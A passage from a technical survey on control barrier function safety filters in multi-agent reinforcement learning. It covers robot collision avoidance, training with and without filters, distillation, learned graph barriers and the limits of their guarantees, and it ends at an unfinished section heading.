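Deadlock is provably impossible if every nominal controller commands acceleration from rest and one robot has precedence over all the others. At standstill, the derivative of stopping distance with respect to speed is zero, so $L_g h$ is zero and the CBF condition doesn't limit acceleration. The robot with precedence therefore always starts to move. This works only because slack keeps the QP solvable at such states, and the enlarged safety margin has to compensate for the relaxed constraint.

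In simulations with two robots, swapping the entries of $Q$ reversed the order in which they crossed. When the robot with precedence broke down 10 metres before the centre, the other went first. When it broke down inside the zone, the other stopped safely at the edge but was left waiting. The controller is centralised, and Rostomyan and colleagues simulated no larger team. Their robots never drive backwards, so the method can't clear the single corridor.

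## What a barrier filter does to learning

A recursively feasible filter keeps the agents safe whatever actions their policies output, but it also changes the experience the policies learn from. The agents never collide in training, and a robot often executes a different action from the one its policy selected. The effect on learning depends on whether the algorithm learns from the selected action or the executed one, and on whether the filter stays in place after training.

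### The training loop of MADDPG-CBF

Cai and colleagues built their decentralised barriers into MADDPG and called the result MADDPG-CBF. Each time step has five stages.

1. **Propose.** Each agent's policy network, the actor, outputs an action for what the agent currently observes. The algorithm adds random noise so that the agent explores.
2. **Filter.** The agent collects its cooperative and non-cooperative barriers and solves a QP for the closest action that satisfies them all.
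3. **Execute.** All agents carry out their corrected actions, and the environment returns the next state and the rewards.
4. **Store.** The algorithm saves the state, the corrected actions, the rewards and the next state in a replay buffer, a memory of past transitions. The corrected action overwrites the proposal, so the buffer keeps no record of what the policy wanted to do.
5. **Update.** The algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer and moves agent $i$'s critic towards the target

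$$y = r^i + \gamma\, Q^i\big(x', u'^1, \dots, u'^n\big), \qquad u'^j = \pi'^j(x'^j),$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\pi'$ is a slowly updated copy of the policies. It then adjusts each actor in the direction that raises the critic's value.

The filter is not applied in the last stage, when the critic and actor are updated. The critic's target uses the policies' raw outputs at the next state, and the actor's update evaluates the critic at the actor's raw output. But the critic is trained only on corrected actions. Near another robot, both calculations may therefore need the value of an action that appears in no stored transition, so the critic has to extrapolate.

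In a small test, two agents patrolled a square with sides of length 2 that contained three fixed obstacles. One wandered at random, and the other had to visit five check-in points in order. In five training runs of 5,000 episodes each, MADDPG-CBF had no collisions and plain MADDPG had 12,634. Cai and colleagues report the latter as a collision ratio of 50.5%, the number of collisions divided by the number of episodes. One episode can contain several collisions, so the share of episodes with a collision could be lower.

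The total reward with the filter was about 40,000 from the start of training, whereas plain MADDPG took about 3,200 episodes to converge. This is weak evidence of faster learning. At every step, an agent gained 50 for each nearby object beyond the safe distance and lost 50 for each one within it, so most of the reward came from the filter alone.

The test had only two agents, so no agent could get caught between two teammates. It also had no communication delays and no moving agent that refused to cooperate, although Cai and colleagues give both as reasons for decentralising the filter. They did not run the trained policies without the filter, so the zero reflects the filter and not what the agents learned. The 2021 experiment showed little more than that barrier filters could run inside a multi-agent learning algorithm.

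### Many proposals, one executed action

Suppose the velocity-controlled robots in the corridor are close to each other, with $h = 0.4$ metres and $\alpha = 1$ per second. The joint filter then allows a closing speed of up to 0.4 metres per second. Whether the policies propose +1 and −1 or +0.6 and −0.6, the robots drive at +0.2 and −0.2, reach the same next state and earn the same rewards. Gadipudi and colleagues call this action aliasing, a term they credit to Markgraf and colleagues (2025).

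An algorithm that stores the proposals will learn that full speed is worth as much here as 0.2 metres per second, which is true while the filter is running but badly wrong without it. Xu and colleagues point out that aliasing, where the filter maps many actions to the same one, also flattens the policy gradient, so nothing pushes the proposals back towards the safe range. A critic may even rate the unsafe proposals higher if it generalises from open space, where driving faster usually earns more.

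Storing the executed action, as MADDPG-CBF does, keeps the recorded transitions consistent with the physics. But the buffer then contains no unsafe actions, so an algorithm that searches for the highest-value action can choose one whose value the critic overestimates for lack of data. One could also filter every action in the update, but this would require solving 8,192 QPs per environment step at the batch size and update rate used by Gadipudi and colleagues.

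Some algorithms must learn from the action the policy sampled rather than the filter's corrected action. MAPPO, a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimization, updates a policy by comparing a sampled action's probability before and after the change. The corrected action is not a sample from the policy, so Xu and colleagues store the sampled action with its probability. The filter then counts as part of the environment, and MAPPO learns in that modified environment as it would in any other.

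### When filtering costs no reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical justification for treating the filter as part of the environment. It proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy in the filtered environment, when run through the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that is always safe.

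The main condition concerns the filter. Let $\Omega^\ast$ be the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever, and call an action safe if it can lead only to states in $\Omega^\ast$. A perfect filter $\phi$ satisfies

$$\phi(s,a) \text{ is safe for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ whenever } a \text{ is safe.}$$

The filter corrects every unsafe action and leaves safe actions unchanged. The theorem also requires that training starts inside $\Omega^\ast$, that the dynamics, rewards and filter stay fixed, and that rewards are bounded.

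A perfect filter leaves an already safe policy unchanged, so the policy earns the same with or without the filter. The best filtered policy is therefore at least as good as the best safe one. It cannot be better, because any policy combined with the filter is itself safe. Likewise, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy. Action aliasing does no harm here because the filter stays on.

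In the corridor with velocity commands, the joint filter with $\lambda = 1$ is perfect because it permits exactly the moves that leave $h$ nonnegative. Setting $\lambda = 0.1$ makes it imperfect, since it then slows robots that could still have stopped in time. Equal splits and the backup-horizon CBF are also imperfect because both reject some safe actions.

An imperfect filter need not reduce performance, because the best safe policy may never use the actions that the filter rejects. In dense traffic, however, it can. When Xu and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 for their ten collision-prone policies, the number of vehicles reaching their exits fell from 1.20 to 1.02 per second. They did not retrain the policies for the stricter filter, though doing so might have recovered some of the loss.

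The theorem assumes a single agent in a fixed environment. It therefore covers a team that trains as one agent with one reward, but not agents that learn separately, because each agent's environment then includes teammates whose policies keep changing. A joint QP makes this worse because the action one agent executes also depends on what the others propose.

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Their filters used learned reachability analysis instead of barrier functions. One filter simulated a fallback policy before accepting each action. With it, the car never broke a safety rule during training on either of two tasks, across five random seeds. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, trained without a filter. It also learned faster on the task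 of circling quickly inside a walled square, probably because the unfiltered car kept hitting the wall while exploring.

### Penalties and rewards that reduce interventions

Even when a team of agents keeps its filter, it benefits from policies that rarely trigger it, because frequent corrections can slow the agents down. Designers teach such policies with two kinds of signal, both of which distinguish between proposed actions that the filter treats the same way.

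An intervention penalty charges the agent for the difference between the proposed and the executed action. In the version of Xu and colleagues, each vehicle loses

$$\zeta\,\Delta t\left(\frac{|a - a_{\text{nom}}|}{v_{\max}} + \frac{|\omega - \omega_{\text{nom}}|}{\delta_{\max}}\right),$$

where $a$ is the acceleration, $\omega$ the steering rate, $\delta_{\max}$ the largest steering angle and $\zeta = 3$ the weight. A velocity version in the corridor would charge most for a proposal of +1, less for +0.6 and nothing for +0.2, although the robot drives at 0.2 in all three cases.

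A barrier reward measures instead how far the proposal violates the CBF condition,

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\big(\dot h(x, u_{\text{nom}}) + \alpha h(x),\ 0\big).$$

With $h = 0.4$ metres, proposals of ±1 give −1.6, proposals of ±0.6 give −0.8, and proposals of ±0.2 give zero. The calculation needs no QP, so it also works in training without a filter.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine both signals with a filter that runs only during training. They tested each part on a single simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random environments:

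| Training method | Success with the filter at run time | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward terms | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward terms only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that had never had one. With the filter on, the robot could head straight for its goal and rely on the corrections to steer it around obstacles. Adding the reward terms during training removed most of this dependence.

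The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is too small to show that filtering during training improves the final policy. With random disturbances added to the motion, the gap grew to 91.7% against 87.6%. The clearest benefit was during training itself, when the robots with the filter avoided safety violations. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with their method. It walked round obstacles and climbed stairs 0.3 metres high without a run-time filter, while a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet on those stairs.

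A barrier reward for a team has to assign each joint violation to individual agents. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) evaluates the barrier condition for each pair of vehicles, using the actions that both propose. Each violation becomes a penalty between 0 and −1 that grows linearly with the violation up to a threshold. A vehicle's safety reward combines the average of its penalties for other vehicles with its penalties for the two road boundaries. At a simulated four-way intersection, this reward gave better overall task performance than rewards based on distance or time to collision, and was less sensitive to its settings.

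### A barrier reward that looks ahead

Xu and colleagues obtained a less favourable result for rewards that use a one-step condition. Such a reward is as myopic as a one-step filter. They replaced the one-step condition with their filter's backup value $B_e$, the smallest safety margin along a full braking manoeuvre. For each constraint $e$, the reward uses

$$\mu_e = B_e(x_{k+1}) - (1-\lambda)\max\big(B_e(x_k),\,0\big),$$

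where $x_{k+1}$ is the state that the proposed actions would produce. A negative $\mu_e$ leads to a penalty.

The maximum matters because training without a filter also reaches states where braking can no longer prevent a violation. Suppose $B_e$ is −1 metre and $\lambda = 0.2$. Without the maximum, an action that raised $B_e$ to −0.8 metres would incur no penalty, although the vehicles still could not stop in time. With the maximum, the penalty shrinks but remains until braking can prevent a violation again.

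They trained ten policies with each of three rewards, five on a roundabout and five on an intersection, and then ran all of them without a filter:

| Safety reward | Collisions per km, own map | Collisions per km, unseen map | Vehicles reaching their exit per second, own map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Backup-horizon barrier | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 |

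Each of the three rewards was added to the same task reward, which included a collision penalty. On the training map, policies with the look-ahead reward collided about one-seventeenth as often as those with the time-to-collision reward, and almost as many vehicles reached their exits. At the end of training, the look-ahead policies drove at 38 to 40% of the speed limit, compared with 47 to 51% for the others, which may account for some of the difference in collisions. The one-step barrier reward was only slightly better than the time-to-collision reward on the training map and worse on the other map.

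On the unseen map, even the best policies collided 0.59 times per kilometre, nearly twelve times as often as on the training map. Although they had learned from the reward to drive safely during training, they still needed a filter on the new map.

### Fine-tuning behind the filter

Further training on the new map could help, but without a filter the vehicles would learn by colliding there. Xu and colleagues took the ten collision-prone policies from their earlier filter comparison and trained each one further on both maps, with the filter running and the intervention penalty in the reward. None of the 20 runs had a collision.

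Afterwards they switched the filter off to see what the policies themselves had learned. Collisions had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, mostly within the first 40 of 100 training iterations. The number of vehicles reaching their exits rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so they had not become safe by standing still. When the filter was on, it changed 6.1% of actions, down from 13.7%.

Further training with the time-to-collision reward and no filter lowered the rate only to 0.59, and the vehicles collided 2.29 times per kilometre during training. The look-ahead barrier reward without a filter produced about the same final safety as filtered training, but with 0.96 collisions per kilometre during training. Model predictive shielding with the intervention penalty also ended at 0.04. The improvement therefore does not depend on the backup-horizon CBF in particular.

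The experiment does not separate the filter's effect from the penalty's, since every filtered run used both. The CBF-RL results suggest that much of the effect comes from the penalty, because the robot trained with the filter alone still depended on the filter. The policies had also crashed many times in earlier training, so they did not learn collision avoidance from corrections alone. A rate of 0.04 collisions per kilometre is still one every 25 kilometres, which is far too many for real cars without a filter.

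HMARL-CBF, a hierarchical method, keeps the barriers but has high-level policies select skills, while barrier constraints limit how the agents execute them. In the corridor, the skills could be driving through and backing out. Even where the filter turns many velocities into one, these skills would remain distinct choices with different outcomes, so a high-level policy could still learn which works. However, selecting a skill does not make the constraints feasible, so the barriers need the same guarantees as before.

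### Removing the filter after training

Outside a simulator, a team of agents may have no central computer to solve the joint QP. Gadipudi and colleagues train with a centralised filter and then run each agent on its own policy, with no filter and no communication.

The first test switched off the filter after training. Three agents controlled by acceleration commands had trained with SAC and the filter in an arena with four obstacles. Without the filter, they collided in 98.3% of episodes. All of them still reached their goals, so the policies had learned the task but depended on the filter for safety.

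Their method replaces SAC with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never asks for the value of an action outside the buffer. IQL trains a second network, $V(o)$, to estimate how well the executed actions have turned out, with errors weighted so that the estimate leans towards the better ones. The critic's target becomes

$$r + \gamma V(o'),$$

which contains no next action. The actor then learns to imitate the executed, safe actions, and copies those with higher values more closely. Transitions in which the filter intervened can count up to six times as much.

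This handles aliasing but leaves a gap in the data. Because the filter prevents near-collisions, the buffer contains hardly any, and a policy run without the filter may make a small mistake and enter a state it has never trained on. Gadipudi and colleagues fill the gap by distillation, training the policy to reproduce the filter's output. At each update, they assemble 256 states without running the environment. Of these, 40% place agents within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other and moving towards it. The rest come from the buffer, half of them slightly shifted. In each state, a simple controller proposes an action towards the goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to output the corrected action.

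An agent that relies on local information cannot copy the joint filter exactly. In the corridor at $h = 0.4$ metres, the filter gives robot 1 a velocity of 0.2 metres per second if both robots try to advance at full speed. If robot 2 tries to stand still instead, the filter gives robot 1 a velocity of 0.7 metres per second and makes robot 2 back away at 0.3. Robot 1 can't tell which velocity is right without robot 2's intended velocity. However, safety doesn't require an exact copy as long as each robot roughly keeps to its half of the pair constraint.

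### How much safety the distillation loss guarantees

Let $\nu$ be the residual, the amount by which an unfiltered action violates the CBF condition. For robots with velocity commands,

$$\nu(x) = \max\big(0,\ -\alpha h(x) - \dot h(x, \pi(x))\big).$$

If the policy's joint action differs from the filter's by $e$, the residual is at most $e$ for an obstacle and $\sqrt2\,e$ for a pair of agents, provided that the filter's own action satisfies the condition. A policy that imitates the filter closely therefore has a small residual. Because distance is a convex function of position, each step satisfies

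$$h(x_{t+1}) \geq (1 - \alpha\Delta t)\,h(x_t) - \Delta t\,\nu(x_t) .$$

Suppose the agents start in the safe set and the residual never exceeds $\bar\nu$. Adding up the losses gives a geometric series:

$$h(x_t) \geq -\Delta t\,\bar\nu \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha\Delta t)^k = -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha} .$$

The barrier function can fall below zero by at most the residual divided by $\alpha$, however long the agents run. The slack bound of Rostomyan and colleagues has the same form. Here $\alpha = 3$ per second and $\Delta t = 0.05$ seconds, so the effect of an error shrinks by 15% each step and errors don't accumulate.

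The filter also adds a safety margin of 0.2 metres between agents and 0.075 metres between agents and obstacles. Agents therefore cannot collide with each other if the residual of every pair stays below $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ metres per second, or with an obstacle if the residual for that obstacle stays below $3 \times 0.075 = 0.225$ metres per second. The lower limit for obstacles is consistent with the experiments, in which most collisions in crowded scenes were with obstacles.

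Training only makes the residual small on average over the generated states. To bound the probability of a collision, Gadipudi and colleagues assume that the running agents visit no region more than $C$ times as often as the training samples it. Then, for every constraint with margin $\rho$ and every time step,

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \leq \frac{C\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2} .$$

This bound is loose. One of their local policies for five agents had a typical residual of 0.05 metres per second, and they measured a $C$ of at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls. The formula gives a bound of about 4% per step for an obstacle. An episode can last 1,000 steps, so the single-step bounds can add up to far more than 100% and guarantee nothing about a whole episode. The policy actually collided in 0.7% of episodes.

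The theory is more useful as a guide to what training should reduce. Across 21 policies for velocity-controlled agents, those with lower distillation loss tended to have fewer collisions, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a similar bound for agents with acceleration commands, but errors from the finite time step can be almost as large as the margin, so they rely on measurements for those agents.

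### What the filter-free policies achieved

In the main test, agents started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side through a group of obstacles. With local sensing, the distilled policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, 300 in each of six settings. Two of the settings had only one agent. A setting with a true collision rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no collisions in 300 episodes.

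Policies that observed the whole scene did worse in the most crowded setting, which had three agents and four obstacles. They collided in 7.3% of episodes under velocity commands and 8.3% under acceleration commands, always with obstacles. They cut through narrow gaps between obstacles, whereas the agents with local sensing waited. Waiting meant that fewer of those agents reached their goals, 95.4% and 93.4% compared with 99.7% and 98.9% of the agents that observed the whole scene.

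Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the policies they compared also used different networks. The local policies used attention, which processes each nearby object separately, and the others used a plain network with a fixed list of inputs. An attention network trained with an unlimited sensing radius had no collisions in the same setting under acceleration commands. The type of network may therefore matter more than the amount of information it receives.

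A multi-agent version of CBF-RL, built on SAC for comparison, collided in 23 to 67% of episodes when several agents were controlled by acceleration commands. In the setting with four obstacles, few of its agents reached their goals even with the filter on. Its reward penalises approaching any constraint, and every route through a crowded crossing approaches one. The comparison does not test the original CBF-RL system, which controlled a single robot with a different learning algorithm.

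Removing one component at a time shows how much each contributes to safety. The table gives the share of episodes with collisions and, after the slash, the share of agents that reached their goals. All policies were trained with three agents, and the last column gives their results in teams of 16 without further training.

| Learning method | 3 agents, 4 obstacles | 16 agents, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
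| SAC | 98.3% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% / 99.9% | 100% / 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% / 95.4% | 13.0% / 99.6% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% / 93.4% | 7.0% / 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% / 93.2% | 2.0% / 92.6% |

Replacing SAC with IQL cut collisions from 98.3% to 8.0%, as one would expect if aliasing causes most of them. Distillation eliminated the remaining collisions, and it eliminated collisions with SAC too. In the larger team, the policy that only imitated the filter was the safest, but fewer of its agents reached their goals. Giving reward more weight relative to distillation raised the share of goals reached by three agents to as much as 97.9%, but it also raised collisions among 16 agents to 36%.

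The standard version, with IQL and distillation, had no collisions in teams of up to eight agents. When starts and goals were random, its collision rate stayed below 1% for up to 16 agents and reached 3.3% for 20.

Gadipudi and colleagues also flew groups of three and five small Crazyflie quadrotors without a filter. A motion-capture system and a ground computer supplied each drone's observations and ran its policy. In 17 of 18 flights, all drones reached their goals without contact. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow opening between obstacles and touched. Both had followed their commands closely, so the policy had steered them into each other.

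## When the barrier function is itself learned

Every barrier filter so far has used a hand-written function, such as the distance between two robots or the gap left after braking. For many machines, nobody knows a suitable formula. For example, *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) models drones whose commands set how fast they tilt. The tilt determines the horizontal acceleration, so one must differentiate the horizontal distance between two drones three times before a tilt command appears. A high-order CBF can be built from that distance, but it doesn't account for the limit on how fast a drone can tilt.

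Limited sensing makes the search harder. A drone that detects obstacles by LiDAR (laser beams that measure distance) receives a set of points, and its barrier must be a function of those points. Its neighbours also move in and out of sensing range. A formula with a fixed list of inputs cannot include a new neighbour. Its value may also jump when one arrives, but the usual proof of forward invariance needs $h$ to change smoothly.

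The alternative is to train a neural network $h_\theta$ to act as the barrier, usually together with the agents' policy. The trained network is only a candidate CBF, because training does not show that every safe state has a permitted action.

### A loss with three terms

Let $z$ be what an agent observes at one moment and $z'$ what it observes one time step later. With small variations, Qin and the developers of the graph-based barriers described below minimise

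$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{safe}}\big[\gamma - h_\theta(z)\big]^+ + \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{unsafe}}\big[\gamma + h_\theta(z)\big]^+ + \eta\sum_{z}\Big[\gamma - \frac{h_\theta(z') - h_\theta(z)}{\Delta t} - \alpha h_\theta(z)\Big]^+ ,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ is the larger of the bracket and zero, $\gamma$ is a small margin such as 0.01 or 0.02, and $\eta$ is a weight.

The first term pushes $h$ above zero on safe states. Qin and colleagues apply the third term only where $h$ is nonnegative, so without the first term, a network that was negative everywhere would have zero loss but treat no state as safe. The second term pushes $h$ below zero on unsafe states. Without it, a constant positive network would satisfy the other two terms, and a filter built on it would not prevent any collisions.

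These two terms alone would train a classifier that separates safe from unsafe states. The third term makes the network a barrier by penalising every sampled step in which $h$ falls faster than the CBF condition allows. If $\alpha = 1$ per second and $h$ drops from 0.50 to 0.40 in a tenth of a second, $h$ is falling at 1 per second when the condition allows 0.5, so with $\gamma = 0.02$ the penalty is 0.52.

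Training can remove this penalty by changing either the barrier or the policy, because $z'$ depends on the actions of both the agent and its neighbours. The agents therefore learn together how much each gives way, whereas the filters described earlier fixed each agent's share of responsibility in advance. Qin and colleagues compare the barrier to a contract among the agents.

Another loss term keeps the policy close to a simple controller that steers towards the goal. Qin and colleagues know the equations of motion and differentiate the loss directly, so their method is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. It needed about a thousandth of the data they gave the MARL algorithms in their comparison.

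### Reading a changing set of neighbours

The barrier function and policy in Qin and colleagues' method take as input an agent's own state and the states of the neighbours it observes. The same network layer maps each neighbour's state to a vector. The next layer takes the maximum of each entry across neighbours, so the result has the same length regardless of the number of neighbours and does not depend on their order.

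Networks trained with eight agents were copied to control up to 1,024. If an action violates the learned barrier's CBF condition at run time, the agent adjusts the action in small steps until the condition holds or it reaches a step limit. In a simulated maze with 1,024 drones, this correction was used in about 17% of time steps and raised the safety rate from 97.4% to 99.56%.

That barrier doesn't distinguish teammates from obstacles, as Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, point out. If it treats every neighbour as an obstacle, the agents are overcautious, and if it treats an obstacle as a teammate, an agent may wait for a wall to move aside. Their graph control barrier function (GCBF) represents the surroundings as a graph. The nodes are agents and the points where LiDAR beams hit something,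 and each node carries a label for its type. An edge from node $j$ to agent $i$ carries their relative position and, where the motion requires it, their relative velocity or heading. The barrier value is

$$h_i = \psi\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,q_{ij}\Big),$$

where a network computes the features $q_{ij}$ from each edge, a second one computes the attention weights $w_{ij}$, which measure how much each neighbour matters, and $\psi$ is a third network. A graph network of the same kind serves as the policy.

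The 2023 version was trained with 16 agents. In teams of more than 1,000, at least half the agents reached their goals without a collision, while the competing methods failed almost completely. But it sometimes caused deadlock by switching at run time between a goal-seeking controller and the learned safe one, and it did not account for limits on the actions.

### Labels from simulated futures

Limits on the actions make it hard to decide which states belong in the first sum of the loss. In an earlier example, two corridor robots closing at 2 metres per second had to start braking at a distance of 2.5 metres to stay 0.5 metres apart. At 2.4 metres they are still far enough apart, but they can no longer stop in time. If the designer labels this state safe, the first sum requires a positive $h$ there, which no valid barrier can have. The 2023 GCBF labelled its states this way.

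*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) labels states by running the current policy forward in simulation for a fixed number of steps, 32 in most of its tests. A state counts as safe if the agent stays clear of everything throughout the run, and as unsafe if the agent is already in collision. The first two sums exclude all other states.

The simulation must cover the stopping time. In the corridor example, the robots would still be 0.9 metres apart after a second of full braking, but would breach the minimum distance about half a second later. A one-second simulation would therefore mislabel the state. Shortening the horizon to four steps lowered the safety rate. With 64 steps, no agents collided, but training was slower and 98% of agents reached their goals.

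GCBF+ also changes the loss term that steers agents towards their goals. Near another agent, the goal-seeking action may be unsafe, in which case a policy can't both copy it and satisfy the CBF condition. GCBF+ therefore corrects the action with a joint QP that uses the barrier learned so far, then trains the policy to copy the corrected action. This allows the safety and goal terms to reach zero together. After training, each agent runs its own network without solving a QP or exchanging messages.

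The main theorem states that a single function $h$ keeps a team of any size safe if it satisfies the CBF condition for every agent in every state and is positive only when no agents are in collision. This works because an agent's barrier depends only on its surroundings, and only a limited number of agents can fit within sensing range without touching. The barrier must also not react to a neighbour at the very edge of that range, so that $h$ doesn't jump when one enters. In training, the attention weights fell towards zero there without an explicit constraint. But they come from a softmax function, whose outputs are never exactly zero, so the trained network meets this requirement only approximately.

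### A barrier without a model

GCBF+ still needs known equations of motion and a controller that can reach the goal. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements. Its algorithm, DGPPO, extends MAPPO and learns from simulated experience alone.

It obtains the barrier by evaluating a policy. Let $h(x)$ be an ordinary safety margin, such as distance minus the required separation, and let

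$$V(x_0) = \min_{k \geq 0}\, h(x_k)$$

be the smallest margin that ever occurs if the agents follow their current policy from $x_0$. This $V$ satisfies the discrete CBF condition for the same reason as the backup value of Xu and colleagues, with the current policy in place of the braking manoeuvre: one step later, the minimum covers only states that the old one covered, so it can't be lower. (DGPPO uses the opposite sign for $h$, which changes nothing.) Xu and colleagues calculate their minimum from a model, while DGPPO trains a network to predict it from experience.

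Training alternates between improving this prediction and improving the policy. If the sampled action satisfies the barrier condition, the policy learns from the task reward as in MAPPO. If not, the algorithm ignores the reward and makes the action less likely in proportion to the violation. It estimates this change from sampled actions and their probabilities, so it needs no model of the motion.

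DGPPO must run the policy twice, once with random exploration to improve the policy and once without to measure $V$. Using the exploratory runs for both purposes made the agents less safe and worse at their task. Replacing the learned barrier with the raw margin $h$ lowered the safety rate by about 15% in a test where agents push a package from the inside.

In the main experiments, three agents learned seven tasks, including covering a set of targets, forming a line and turning a heavy bar together. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings throughout. DGPPO came closest to combining a safety rate near 100% with a low task cost, while methods that weighed a penalty against the reward achieved either high safety or low cost, depending on the task and the chosen weight. DGPPO did about as well on the line task with five and seven agents.

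DGPPO can also avoid some deadlocks because it optimises the total cost over time. When a large obstacle stood between the agent and its goal, the DGPPO agent went round it, while a GCBF+ agent stopped because standing still was the safe action closest to heading straight for the goal.

Independent tests were less flattering, since Choi and colleagues recorded frequent near collisions with DGPPO in their drone simulations.

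### A learned correction for a finished policy

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, learn the task and safety separately. They first train a policy with MAPPO and freeze it. A graph network then learns a barrier and a correction, which the agent adds to the frozen policy's action. The loss contains the three barrier terms and a fourth that penalizes differences between the corrected action and the output of a QP. Freezing the policy means the safety network doesn't have to adapt to a policy that is still changing.

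They tested it on a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks without colliding or leaving the area:

| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no safety constraint | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO with a learned penalty weight | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MACPO, which limits each update to respect the constraint | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| Frozen MAPPO with the graph barrier | 3.3% | 82.9% |

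Deng and colleagues' table shows a 3.3% violation rate, slightly higher than MACPO's, although they describe this as "zero-violation" safety. The correction greatly improves safety with a small loss in coverage. It can't guarantee zero violations, because at run time the agent executes whatever the network outputs and nothing checks the barrier condition. The paper doesn't give the team size. It also defines the violation rate as one minus the coverage rate, which doesn't match the numbers in the table.

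### What 1,024 agents show

The large tests are the strongest evidence for learned barriers, but the figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Method | Agents in training | Agents in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, drones in a maze | 8 | 1,024 | Agents were at a safe distance 99.56% of the time |
| GCBF | 16 | Over 1,000 | At least 50% reached their goals without ever colliding |
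| GCBF+, 128 obstacles | 8 | 1,024 | Over 98% reached their goals without ever colliding |
| DGPPO | 8 | 512 | 98.5% never collided, and the cost was 9% higher than with 8 agents |

Qin and colleagues average the safety rate over time as well as agents. With 1,024 drones, a rate of 99.56% means that four or five of them are too close to something at a typical moment. The other rates are much stricter because they count an agent as unsafe if it collides even once. Under DGPPO, a rate of 98.5% with 512 agents means that about eight collide in each run.

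The number of agents is also a poor measure of how crowded they are. GCBF+ trained eight agents in a square with sides of length 4, and each could sense others up to 0.5 away. The test in the table spread 1,024 agents over a square with sides of length 32 or, in three dimensions, a cube with sides of length 12. The test square was only twice as dense as the training square, and an agent at a random starting position in it has on average fewer than one other agent within sensing range. The cube was less crowded than its training environment. The test therefore contains many more encounters than training, but each is much like those the agents trained on.

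A separate test without obstacles put up to 1,024 agents into a square with sides of length 8, where each agent would have about a dozen others in range. GCBF+ remained safer than the methods it was compared with, but the share of agents that reached their goals declined. Zhang and colleagues suspect deadlocks, which the goal-seeking controller can't resolve.

Performance also depends on the agents' dynamics. In the summary of the harder tests, which used nonlinear dynamics, the success rate was just over 55% for GCBF+ and below 10% for the 2023 version. DGPPO kept its safety rate only while the density stayed the same, and according to the DGPPO paper, it can't be used in environments much denser than those it was trained in.

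GCBF+ did better than the hand-made barrier, but that barrier was of the high-order type, which doesn't account for limits on the actions. A decentralised QP with $\alpha = 0.1$ was about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer of its agents reached their goals. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter required more than the agents' actuators could deliver, and they collided. The team separately compared GCBF+ with the braking-distance barrier, which does account for action limits, for agents with simple acceleration commands.

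### Why a low loss is not a proof

The loss is computed from the CBF condition only at sampled states. Suppose two velocity-controlled robots in the corridor follow a learned policy that satisfies the condition everywhere except in a strip 2 millimetres wide, just inside the boundary of the safe set, where they keep approaching each other at 0.1 metres per second. If training uses 1,000 gaps drawn at random between 0 and 5 metres beyond the minimum, there is a 67% chance that none falls in the strip, in which case the loss is zero.

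The robots are much more likely to reach the faulty strip. If both keep trying to advance from $h = 1.5$ metres with $\alpha = 1$ per second, $h$ shrinks exponentially and enters the strip after 6.6 seconds. The robots break the safety rule 0.02 seconds later. Although the fault covers only 0.04% of the sampled range, it causes a violation every time the robots advance as fast as the barrier condition allows, which a goal-seeking policy tends to do.

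Collecting data with the current policy helps, because the samples then come from states that the agents visit. Qin and colleagues and the GCBF+ team both do this. The margin $\gamma$ also helps. If the quantity inside the third bracket changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and a sample meets the condition with a margin of 0.02, then every state within 0.02 of that sample meets the condition too. Covering an interval of length 1 then takes 25 samples.

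Covering the state space with a grid of samples soon becomes impossible as neighbours are added. For agents with acceleration commands in the plane, each neighbour contributes four variables, two for relative position and two for relative velocity. With one neighbour, a grid over a cube with sides of length 1 needs $25^4$ samples, or about 390,000. With two neighbours it needs $1.5 \times 10^{11}$, and with four it needs $2 \times 10^{22}$. The theorem behind GCBF+ requires even more coverage, because its condition must hold for every arrangement of neighbours within sensing range. At the sensing radius and agent size in the GCBF+ tests, about 90 neighbours fit within range without touching, whereas an agent in a team of eight never has more than seven.

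### What verification, bounds and tests can certify

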